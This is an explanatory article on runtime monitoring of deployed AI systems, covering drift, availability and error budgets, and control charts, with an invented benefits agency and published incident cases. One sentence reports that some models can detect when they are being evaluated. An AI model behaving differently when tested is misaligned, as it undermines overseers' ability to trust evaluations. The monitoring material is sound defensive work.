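# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI systems: uptime, output distributions and subgroup concentration

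## What has to be watched once an AI system is in use?

Runtime monitoring means continuously measuring an AI system while people rely on it. The organisation running the system records its inputs, its outputs and how long each answer takes. At short intervals, it computes a few figures from these records and compares them with earlier figures. A *monitor* is any procedure that does this repeatedly and raises an alert when a figure crosses a set limit. Monitoring is meant to show whether the system is available, whether its outputs have changed, and whether those changes are concentrated in particular groups of people.

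Runtime monitoring is older than modern AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, traces it to DevOps, which builds automated checks into software work and was gaining ground by 2008, and to MLOps, its later counterpart for machine learning. Crash reports are not enough for learned models, because a model can run without software errors and still give bad answers.

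Consider an invented benefits agency that receives 2,000 applications a day. It has bought a scoring tool from a software company. The company is the tool's *provider*, and the agency, which uses the tool on real cases, is its *deployer*. The tool gives each application a *confidence score* between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the applicant is to be entitled to the benefit, and approves every application that scores 0.5 or more. In the past period that the agency uses for comparison, the tool approved 60% of applications. That share is the *approval rate*. The scores fell into four bands of equal width:

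| Score | Share of applications | Applications a day | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to under 0.25 | 15% | 300 | Refused |
| 0.25 to under 0.5 | 25% | 500 | Refused |
| 0.5 to under 0.75 | 35% | 700 | Approved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25% | 500 | Approved |

Group B makes up 10% of applicants. The tool approved 54% of them, compared with 60.7% of everyone else. On an average day, that comes to 108 approvals among 200 people in group B and 1,092 among the other 1,800. The gap could reflect a real difference in entitlement or a fault in the tool, and these figures alone are not enough to tell which.

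### Valid answers that are wrong

Suppose the agency's database starts to send monthly incomes in a field where the tool expects annual ones. Every applicant appears to earn a twelfth of their real income, and the tool approves people it should refuse. A check on the servers would find nothing wrong, because each response still arrives in a fraction of a second and contains a valid number between 0 and 1. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call such events silent failures in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources. In a silent failure, the system stays up and returns technically valid responses while its accuracy or fairness gets worse.

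Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that, from August 2025, sent some requests for the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different purpose. The fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across its machines then increased the share, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Those users still received answers, but of lower quality. The company's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Early complaints looked much like ordinary user feedback.

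### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

A test before release covers only the conditions its designers thought of. Rao and colleagues point out that controlled tests leave out most of the variety of real use, that many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, and that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that good benchmark results do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. The report cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

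Amsterdam's case resembles the invented agency's. The city built a model to pick out welfare applications that merited investigation, and it took unusual care over fairness. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes what happened, using city documents and analyses that the city ran at the newsroom's request. In a first trial, which used applications from 2021 and 2022 and had no consequences for the applicants, the model wrongly selected people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared in testing. In its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the city claims that the model treated groups more equally than the existing procedure on almost all sensitive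 characteristics.

In a live pilot in mid-2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also produced more investigations while barely improving the odds that an investigation would find anything, and the city shelved it in November.

Lighthouse Reports could explain why the system flagged too many people for investigation, but not why its bias reversed. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged about 7% of the people they dealt with in their ordinary work. A cut-off that suited the training data would therefore flag too many people in real life. Nobody seems to have predicted the reversal of the bias, and it came to light only because the city kept measuring.

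Amsterdam's model was used on a population unlike the one it was trained on. In other cases the system itself changes after release. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to the company's programming assistant in March and April 2026. One was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the assistant worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, showed no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

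### Six kinds of monitoring

Monitoring covers much more than approval rates. Rao and colleagues divide it into six categories in NIST AI 800-4, a report published in March 2026. The examples in the right-hand column below are from the invented agency.

| Category | Question | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Has the approval rate moved away from 60%? |
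| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Does every application get a score in good time? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do caseworkers understand the scores or just wave them through? |
| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | Can applicants learn which false answers raise a score? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Is the lower approval rate for group B lawful? |
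| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Are poor households better off? |

Measuring uptime, output distributions and subgroup outcomes falls under functionality and operational monitoring, and under the parts of compliance that concern unequal treatment and legally required records. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are not sharp. Their large-scale impacts category, for example, includes one participant's question about how to tell whether certain groups suffer more than their share of adverse events.

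The team started with 23 papers and a draft list of categories. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops, with 33 federal staff, 26 outside specialists and 157 people from a NIST consortium of companies and researchers. It asked the consortium group to devise its own categories before judging the draft. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the collection of papers, which had grown to 87, into six final categories.

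This method maps expert opinion and cannot show which monitors work. That opinion is fairly bleak, and Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Monitoring also looks limited in practice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a post-release surveillance plan. Few monitors of any kind are published with a trial on a live system.

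### The terms of comparison

Most monitors share a basic design. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, describes it as comparing a distribution from recent data with one from a reference. The monitor computes a measure of the distance between them and signals a shift when the distance exceeds a threshold.

The *reference period* is the span of past operation, or the set of validation data, used to calculate the normal figures. For the agency, it is the period when the tool approved 60% of applications. The *window* is the batch of recent cases used to calculate the current figure, such as yesterday's 2,000 applications. Either choice can go wrong. Amsterdam's model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two side by side. Any faults in the reference period also become part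 of the normal figures. If the tool has always been unfair to group B, a monitor that looks only for change will not flag a 54% approval rate.

A *label* is the correct answer for a case, such as a caseworker's finding that an applicant was entitled to the benefit, made after a full review of the file. Dolin and colleagues note that labels are often late, costly or impossible to get after a system is released. If the agency wrongly refuses someone who never appeals, that case may have no label. Labels can also be doubtful. Amsterdam admitted that its labelling left room for subjective judgement.

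Three more terms describe what may change between the reference period and the window. Here $X$ stands for the contents of an application, $Y$ for the correct answer and $\hat{Y}$ for the tool's output.

- *Input drift* is a change in the kinds of cases that arrive, or in $P(X)$. A factory closes, and the agency hears from many more people who have just lost a job.
- *Output drift* is a change in the tool's decisions or scores, or in $P(\hat{Y})$. The approval rate falls from 60% to 55%, or it stays at 60% while scores bunch up around the middle.
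- *Concept drift* is a change in how cases relate to correct answers, or in $P(Y \mid X)$. Parliament raises the income limit, and people whom the tool used to refuse correctly are now entitled.

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) define the three this way, under slightly different names, in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of monitoring research, but other writers use the terms differently. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution $P(X, Y)$, which includes input drift. They call the narrower change "class drift" and illustrate it with a new tax law that alters which taxpayers count as compliant. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), on measuring medical devices in use, treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same thing. When a product is said to "detect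 concept drift", it helps to find out which of these meanings the vendor intends.

Each kind of drift leaves different traces. The agency's tool computes its score only from the application, so unless someone alters the tool, its outputs can change only if the applications change. If Parliament raises the income limit and the same sorts of people keep applying, the approval rate stays at 60% and the distribution of scores stays the same, but the tool refuses people who are now entitled. A monitor that looks only at inputs and outputs cannot detect this. But if the applicants are the same as before and the approval rate has moved by more than chance would explain, something between the application form and the decision has changed, perhaps the model or the data feed.

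### What matters and what can be measured today

The agency wants its decisions to be correct, but by this evening it can count only how many applications it approved. A stable approval rate is therefore a proxy for correct decisions. Naveed and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that anyone can observe drift in a model's predictions without labels, but that drift alone does not show the predictions have got worse.

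The approval rate can stay the same while decisions get worse. If the tool starts refusing 100 entitled people a day and approving 100 others who are not entitled, it still approves 1,200 out of 2,000. The overall rate can also barely change when a small group is harmed. If group B's approval rate fell from 54% to 44% and no one else's changed, the overall rate would fall by only one point, to 59%. Dolin and colleagues cite this masking effect as a reason to monitor subgroups separately.

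The stand-in can also move when nothing is wrong. After the factory closes, a larger share of applicants may be entitled, in which case the approval rate should rise. Leest and colleagues describe a shopping site that uses a model to predict which customers will leave. Visits from younger users suddenly drop in the model's data. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how young customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format and corrupted the records. The alert is the same in all three cases, so an engineer has to look outside the model, at error logs or the marketing calendar, to tell them apart.

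A stand-in measure also becomes less useful once people try to control it. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control, and the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. If the agency's managers demanded an approval rate of 60%, staff could meet it by shifting the 0.5 cut-off a little each morning. The rate would then stay near 60% during almost any failure, and the monitor would not raise an alert.

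The approval rate is still useful. It is very easy to compute, covers every case, and would reveal the mistaken income field within a day, whereas a sample of fully reviewed files might take months to do so. An alert on the approval rate is a reason to pull files and check them, but the agency still needs to review some files in weeks without one.

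## How do operators know that the system is available and answering properly?

The agency cannot interpret its approval rate until it knows how many applications the tool scored. *Availability* is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service works. The *error rate* is the share of requests that fail. A *service-level objective* is a stated target for such figures. The agency might require that, over any 30 days, the tool gives 99.9% of applications a score in the right form within two seconds. The remaining 0.1% is the *error budget*, the amount of failure the agency accepts.

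Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of failure. The agency receives 60,000 applications in that time, so the same target applied to requests allows 60 failures. A 43-minute outage at three in the morning may affect nobody, but if all 2,000 daily applications arrive within eight working hours, the same outage at noon affects about 180 people, three times the monthly allowance for failed requests. Counting requests reflects applicants' experience more closely, although it misses anyone who gave up because the form would not load.

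Operators can also use the budget to judge how urgent a fault is. A fault that spoils 2% of applications, or 40 a day, uses up the month's budget of 60 in a day and a half, so someone should look at it at once. A fault that spoils 0.01%, or six a month, can wait.

Availability falls when services depend on one another. An application passes through a web form, an income database, the provider's model and the system that records the decision. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four work at once $0.999^4 \approx 99.6\%$ of the time, which leaves about 173 minutes of failure in 30 days. A provider's promise of 99.9% availability for its model does not cover the other three services.

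### Slow answers and false successes

*Latency* is the time between sending a request and receiving the answer. Operators describe it with percentiles because an average hides the slow cases. Suppose the tool scores 1,960 of a day's applications in 0.3 seconds each and takes 10 seconds for each of the other 40. The average is only about half a second. The 95th percentile, the time within which the tool answers 95% of requests, is 0.3 seconds. The 99th percentile is 10 seconds, so it shows operators the slow requests, which have used up two-thirds of the month's error budget in one day.

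*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that host freely downloadable language models, using data from the last quarter of 2025. Some hosts were slow on fewer than 0.3% of more than a million calls, while others, with fewer calls, were slow on nearly 5%. The paper does not give its threshold for "slow", and several of its authors work for the business that collected the data.

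Web servers attach a three-digit code to each response, and 200 means success. Li and colleagues found hosts that returned 200 with an empty response or an error message inside it, and they rated both faults as very frequent. Some hosts also reported their own failures under code 400, which is meant for the customer's mistakes. A monitor that computes the error rate from codes alone would count the empty responses as successes. The agency's monitor therefore has to open each response and check that it contains a number between 0 and 1.

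### Health checks and test requests

A *health check* is a small request that a monitor sends every few seconds to find out whether a server is running. If the server does not respond, the software that distributes traffic stops sending it work. A shallow check shows only that a program is responding. A deeper check also runs the model and opens the income database, but if that shared database slows down briefly, every server fails the check at once, and the software may stop sending work to any of them.

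A *synthetic test request* is a made-up case with a known answer. The agency could write 20 imaginary applications, store the score each received when staff last examined the tool, and send one to the tool every five minutes. If an application that used to score 0.81 now scores 0.31, something in the system has changed, because the input is the same. Tests for systems that write text need a looser comparison, because the wording varies from run to run.

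The test has to pass through the same systems as a real application, because a test sent straight to the model would miss the database error in which monthly incomes arrive as annual ones. A score that matches the stored one shows only that the tool behaves as it did before, and the stored score may have been wrong from the start.

Partial faults are harder to catch. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, the chance that at least one of 288 daily tests hits it is $1 - 0.992^{288}$, or about 90%. On average, only two or three tests would hit it, so the fault has to change the answer plainly enough for those few results to stand out.

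### How each failure distorts the approval rate

Suppose the tool runs on ten servers that share the work equally, and one develops a fault but still passes a shallow health check. That server handles 200 applications a day and would normally approve 120 of them. The other nine approve 1,080 out of 1,800. The overall approval rate depends on what the software does with the faulty server's 200 applications.

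| What happens to the 200 applications | Availability that day | Recorded approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| No score within two seconds, and the software leaves them out of the record | 90% | 1,080 of 1,800, or 60% |
| No score within two seconds, and the software records refusals | 90% | 1,080 of 2,000, or 54% |
| Income is missing, and the tool reads it as zero and approves everyone | 100% | 1,280 of 2,000, or 64% |
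| Income data are months old, and the tool refuses everyone | 100% | 1,080 of 2,000, or 54% |
| The model fails, and the software substitutes a score of 0 | 100% | 1,080 of 2,000, or 54% |
| The model fails, and the software substitutes a score of 0.5 | 100% | 1,280 of 2,000, or 64% |

In the first two rows, the software reaches a *timeout*, the time limit after which it stops waiting. When it leaves those cases out, 200 people have no decision, but the approval rate stays at 60% as long as the slow applications are typical. If large families' forms take longest to process and the tool would have approved all 200, the recorded rate drops to 1,000 of 1,800, or 55.6%, even though the tool's decisions on the other applications haven't changed.

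Servers still look healthy when inputs are missing or out of date. Naveed and colleagues list completeness and freshness among the properties to monitor before data reach a model, because data errors can reach a model that is working well without being noticed. For the agency, this means counting the empty income fields each day and recording the age of each income figure. Someone who lost a job last month appears to earn too much for the benefit if the database still holds their old salary.

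The last two rows show *silent fallbacks*, in which the software gives a default answer when the model is unavailable. This can be sensible for an online shop, which can show its bestsellers when its recommendation model is down. At the agency, the default determines whether someone gets money. A programmer might choose 0.5 as a neutral score, but the agency approves everything from 0.5 upwards, so it would approve everyone while the model is unavailable. In Rao and colleagues' terms, the service is consistent, so it passes operational monitoring even though the system no longer works as intended.

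Three different faults in the table produce an approval rate of 54%, and two produce 64%. The agency cannot distinguish these faults by the approval rate, but it can with a few operational figures. If the software marks every timeout and fallback in the record, the agency can count them and compute the approval rate from genuine scores alone. It should also mark its test requests. Two hundred test requests a day, half of them approved, would lower the rate to 59.1% if the monitor counted them as real applicants.

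### How often AI services fail

Many organisations use a model hosted by an outside provider, so the provider's outages also disrupt their systems. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) collected everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published about failures of eight language-model services up to August 2024. The data came from the companies' status pages, so they cover only failures that the companies chose to report.

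At least half of each service's incidents ended within about an hour and twenty minutes. Averages were longer, between two and four hours, because 6% to 8% of each company's incidents lasted more than a day. Incidents began an average of 5.6 days apart on OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, and 5.2 days apart on Anthropic's. But they came in clusters, with 35% of Anthropic's incidents and 29% of OpenAI's beginning within a day of the previous one. Incidents also peaked during the American working day, so the percentage of time a service was down probably understates the share of requests that failed.

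Chu and colleagues trace a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024. Users began complaining around 17:30, and OpenAI started investigating at 17:56. It identified the problem at 20:39 and had a fix in place ten minutes later. Diagnosis took an unusually large share of this outage, whereas checking that a fix had held generally took the most time across the services studied.

The published percentages depend on a convention. OpenAI counts a minute of *partial* outage, which affects only some users, as 0.3 of a minute of full outage. With $T_M$ minutes of major outage and $T_P$ minutes of partial outage in a day, Chu and colleagues compute availability as

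$$A = 1 - \frac{T_M + 0.3\,T_P}{1440}.$$

All 25 outages of Anthropic's API in the data were partial. They lasted 1,675 minutes in total, which the weighting for partial outages reduces to 502. This raises the API's average availability from about 99.72% to 99.92%, enough to meet a 99.9% target.

More recent official figures are mostly lower. OpenAI (2026) published uptime for December 2025 to March 2026 on its status page, and Anthropic (2026) did the same for the 90 days to 10 June. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected both companies' 90-day figures on 4 September. A 99.9% uptime target allows 2.2 hours of downtime in 90 days.

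| Service | Earlier in 2026 | 90 days to 4 September 2026 | Hours lost in those 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | 99.99% | 99.94% | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | 99.91% | 99.64% | 7.8 |
| Claude API | 99.17% | 99.5% | 10.8 |
| claude.ai | 98.82% | 99.4% | 13.0 |

OpenAI warns that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. A customer who uses one overloaded model could have much lower availability in a month than the table shows.

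Uptime looks much worse when incidents are counted in full. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services between January 2025 and October 2026. It contains 303 Anthropic disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours. These total 838 hours, or about 5% of the period if none overlapped. OpenAI's 175 such disruptions total 887 hours. These totals include the whole length of each incident, even if most requests succeeded, whereas official uptime discounts partial failures. Neither figure measures how many of the agency's own requests failed, so the agency has to count those itself.

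The number of incidents depends on how a company files them. For example, Wu merged 35 hourly reports from the Chinese provider Moonshot into one outage. Causes are even harder to establish, because 95% of providers' status reports don't include one. Among the developer disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud supplier, 20% from a new release or changed setting, and 19% from too much demand. The companies that state causes may not be typical.

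User complaints offer a check on what companies report. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis of Downdetector, a site where the public reports faults. The analysts counted the days on which an AI app drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Across four major apps, the count rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Some of the rise may reflect a growing number of users. Complaints on Downdetector can also surge before companies post a notice, as they did on 3 September 2026, according to Notebookcheck. Status pages can themselves fail. Anthropic (2026) recorded that an invalid security certificate prevented users from reaching its page on the morning of 14 August.

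A backup provider may give less protection than the two providers' separate outage rates suggest. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different companies and suggested using one as a backup for another. If ChatGPT and claude.ai failed independently at the September rates, both would be down together for about three minutes in 90 days. On 3 September alone, incidents that the two companies logged overlapped for 78 minutes, although not every request failed during that time. xAI's chatbot Grok had an outage the same day. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies identified no common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence. But customers usually cannot see whether two providers rent the same data centre, so the three-minute figure is a poor basis for planning.

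### When the servers run and the answers get worse

Outage statistics cover failures that someone classified as outages. In a postmortem (a report written after a failure), Anthropic explained three overlapping faults, including the misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025. Users kept receiving answers during all three.

The misrouting, which sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, began on 5 August and was at its worst on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September.

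The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so a question in English could get an answer with Thai characters in the middle. The fault affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

The third bug was the hardest to find. To write each word, the model calculates how likely every candidate is, and the software picks from the most likely ones. Parts of this calculation ran at different numerical precisions, so the software sometimes dropped the most likely word. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they installed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely words sometimes returned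 completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The same question could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to two other models.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance figures and spot checks, and it released changes to a small group of users first. Its evaluations were too noisy to detect the decline. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which kept them from examining the bad answers. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to how the company distributed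 traffic. The earliest entry in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident record on the company's status page, describes two of the faults. It appeared on 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began and after both faults had been fixed.

If the company had been able to count bad answers as failures, an error budget would have made the scale of the problem obvious. Against a 99.9% target, a fault in 0.8% of requests uses up a 30-day budget in less than four days. At 16%, the share of requests misrouted in the worst hour, the budget lasts four and a half hours. The company struggled to recognise bad answers, and its remedies address that. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also added tests for unexpected characters to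 its release process, replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

Anthropic had to publish a comparable account in April 2026, after the three changes to Claude Code. One of the changes shows how a latency target can reduce quality. Some users found the assistant thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. Internal tests had shown that this gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. A dashboard that tracked only response times would have shown an improvement for that whole month.

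The bug that kept erasing the assistant's earlier reasoning took more than a week to trace. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid the bug in most sessions. Each erasure also stopped the system from reusing stored work from the previous turn, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. A monitor on how often the system reused stored work might therefore have raised an alert without anyone judging the quality of the answers. The company's own remedies focus on releases. More of its staff will use the same version as the public, and it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the assistant's standing instructions and gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality.

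## When does a change in the approval rate mean something?

Suppose the agency has ruled out operational faults, and yesterday's approval rate was 58.5% instead of 60%. The tool may have changed, or yesterday's applicants may have been slightly unusual.

If each of $n$ applications independently has a probability $p$ of approval, the *standard error* of the approval rate, its typical distance from $p$, is

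$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{2000}} \approx 0.011.$$

The standard error is 1.1 percentage points, or about 22 approvals a day. A rate of 58.5% is 1.4 standard errors below 60%, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large about one day in six.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. With 200 applications a day it would be 3.5 percentage points, and with 200,000 it would be 0.11. A fixed alarm threshold therefore produces more false alarms in small windows than in large ones. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. One detector used the population stability index, a common measure of the distance between two distributions, with its customary threshold of 0.2. It raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 cases, on 12 days on average with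 150 cases, and on none with 300.

Large windows have the opposite problem. At 200,000 applications a day, a fall of half a percentage point would be much larger than chance would explain, but it might not matter. To avoid this problem, Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether a model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The agency could test the approval rate in the same way.

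The formula also assumes that applications are independent. If advice centres sent them in batches of five similar cases that always got the same decision, the true standard error would be 2.4 points instead of 1.1. Limits calculated from the formula would then produce a false alarm every five or six days. The agency can check for this by calculating the standard deviation of the daily rate over the reference period. If the result is well above 1.1 points, the agency should use it instead of the formula's figure. ISO's standard *Control charts* covers both large variation between batches and dependence from one observation to the next.

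### Limits for a single day

A *Shewhart chart*, named after the engineer Walter Shewhart, plots the figure from each window against a centre line and two fixed limits. The version for proportions is called a p chart. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a manual page from the statistics software company, sets its limits at a chosen multiple of the standard error above and below the centre. The usual multiple is three, hence the name "three-sigma limits":

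$$0.60 \pm 3 \times 0.01095 = 56.7\% \text{ and } 63.3\%.$$

The agency would investigate any day with fewer than 1,135 or more than 1,265 approvals. If nothing has changed, about 0.27% of days will fall outside these limits by chance. The *average run length*, which is the average number of windows before a monitor raises an alert, is then $1/0.0027$, or about 370 days.

These limits are good at catching large failures. If one of the agency's ten servers refuses everyone and the approval rate drops to 54%, the day's figure is 5.5 standard errors below the centre and almost certain to raise an alarm.

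A small, lasting fall is much harder to catch. Suppose the true rate drops to 59% and stays there. A typical day is still well inside the limits, and each day has only about a 1.9% chance of falling outside them. The average run length is therefore about 53 days, and the first month will more likely than not pass without an alarm. At 20 fewer approvals a day, the agency would approve about 1,060 fewer people, on average, before an alarm.

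### Small changes that last

The Shewhart chart is slow here because it judges each day separately. Ten days in a row at 59% are much stronger evidence than one. One way to combine them is an *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA), which mixes each day's rate $p_t$ with the previous average:

$$z_t = \lambda p_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, today's rate has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, the day before's 12.8%, and so on. Averaging smooths out chance, so the limits can be narrower:

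$$0.60 \pm L \times SE \times \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}.$$

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, uses $L = 2.938$ with this $\lambda$. The agency's limits would then settle at about 58.9% and 61.1%.

The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, adds up deviations from the reference rate. Let $y_t = (p_t - 0.60)/0.01095$, the day's deviation in standard errors. To detect a fall, the agency computes

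$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} - y_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds $h$. It subtracts the allowance $k$ every day so that ordinary fluctuations drain away, and the maximum keeps the sum from going below zero. A second sum, with the sign of $y_t$ reversed, detects rises. The usual choice of $k$ is half the change to be detected. A one-point fall is 0.91 standard errors, so $k = 0.46$.

If the approval rate is 58.2%, 60.3% and 58.9% on three consecutive days, all three values are well inside the three-sigma limits. Starting from zero, the sum rises to 1.18, falls to 0.45 and rises to 0.99. If the true rate is 60%, the sum falls by 0.46 a day on average and keeps returning to zero. If the true rate is 59%, it rises by about 0.45 a day and takes around 11 days to reach $h = 5$.

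An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, use for their own charts, gives more exact figures. If $\Delta$ is the average daily change in the sum before the floor at zero applies, and $b = h + 1.166$, then

$$ARL \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}.$$

After the fall, $\Delta = 0.453$ and the average run length is 11.2 days. With no change, $\Delta = -0.46$ and the average run length is about 670 days, or about 335 if the agency also runs the sum for rises. These approximations are close to the values in tables from SAS. For $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the approximation gives 938 days with no change and 10.3 days after a fall of one standard error, while the tables give 931 and 10.4.

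The CUSUM detects the one-point fall in about a fifth of the time, after about 220 lost approvals instead of 1,060. Its false alarms are slightly more frequent, one every 335 days instead of one every 370. Raising $h$ to 5.1 removes that difference and delays detection by about a quarter of a day.

Shewhart charts are still faster for large changes. The textbook chapter gives these average run lengths for charts that look in both directions, to which the approximate approval rates at the agency are added here:

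| Fall in standard errors | Approval rate | Shewhart | CUSUM ($k=0.5$, $h=5$) | EWMA ($\lambda=0.4$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 58.9% | 44 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 57.8% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 56.7% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 55.6% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

For this reason, operators often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together, or use an EWMA as a compromise.

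When a CUSUM raises an alarm, the agency can roughly estimate when the change began by counting back to the day the sum last stood at zero. It can also estimate the current rate. If the sum reached 5.3 after 11 days above zero, the estimate is $60 - 1.095 \times (0.46 + 5.3/11)$, or about 59%. After a repair, the agency can restart the sum at $h/2$ in case the repair didn't work. In the textbook's example, this head start cuts the time to detect a change of one standard error from 10.4 windows to 6.4, while the average run length without a change falls only from 465 to 430.

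CUSUM charts date from 1954, and researchers now apply them to AI systems. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses one to monitor calibration. This requires labels, because it involves checking whether, for example, about 80% of cases scored 0.8 turn out positive.

Tests on clinical risk models illustrate the trade-off between false alarms and missed or late detections when choosing a threshold. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing fairness between subgroups, ran a CUSUM 48 times on windows of 1,200 cases and introduced a shift halfway through each run. With the lowest threshold, it detected 41 of the 48 shifts but raised 59 false alarms, about one every ten windows. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms to 11 and detections to 38, and the median delay among detected shifts rose from zero to two windows. At the agency, one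 false alarm every ten windows would mean three a month from a single chart.

### The cost of many monitors

An organisation usually monitors several figures. Suppose the agency adds charts of average scores, missing fields and approval rates at individual offices, until it has 40. If the charts are independent and each gives one false alarm every 370 days on average, the agency can expect a false alarm about every nine days ($370/40 = 9.25$), or about 40 a year. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong may stop checking the alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

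The simplest remedy is a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of monitors. To get back to one false alarm in 370 days across all 40 charts, the agency would need limits of about four standard errors. Its Shewhart chart would then take around 900 days to detect the fall from 60% to 59%. A CUSUM with $h$ raised to about 9 has the same overall rate of false alarms and still detects the fall in about 20 days.

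Singh reports that the correction sharply reduced false alarms in the simulated monitoring. But the paper's detailed counts for the three detectors concerned are identical with and without the correction, so the study is weak evidence that it reduces false alarms.

Another approach is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. This suits an agency that can investigate some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) recommends one such method, e-BH, which works even when the monitors depend on one another. The agency's charts would certainly depend on one another, because a single database fault could set off dozens at once.

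### Why daily testing at the 5% level misleads

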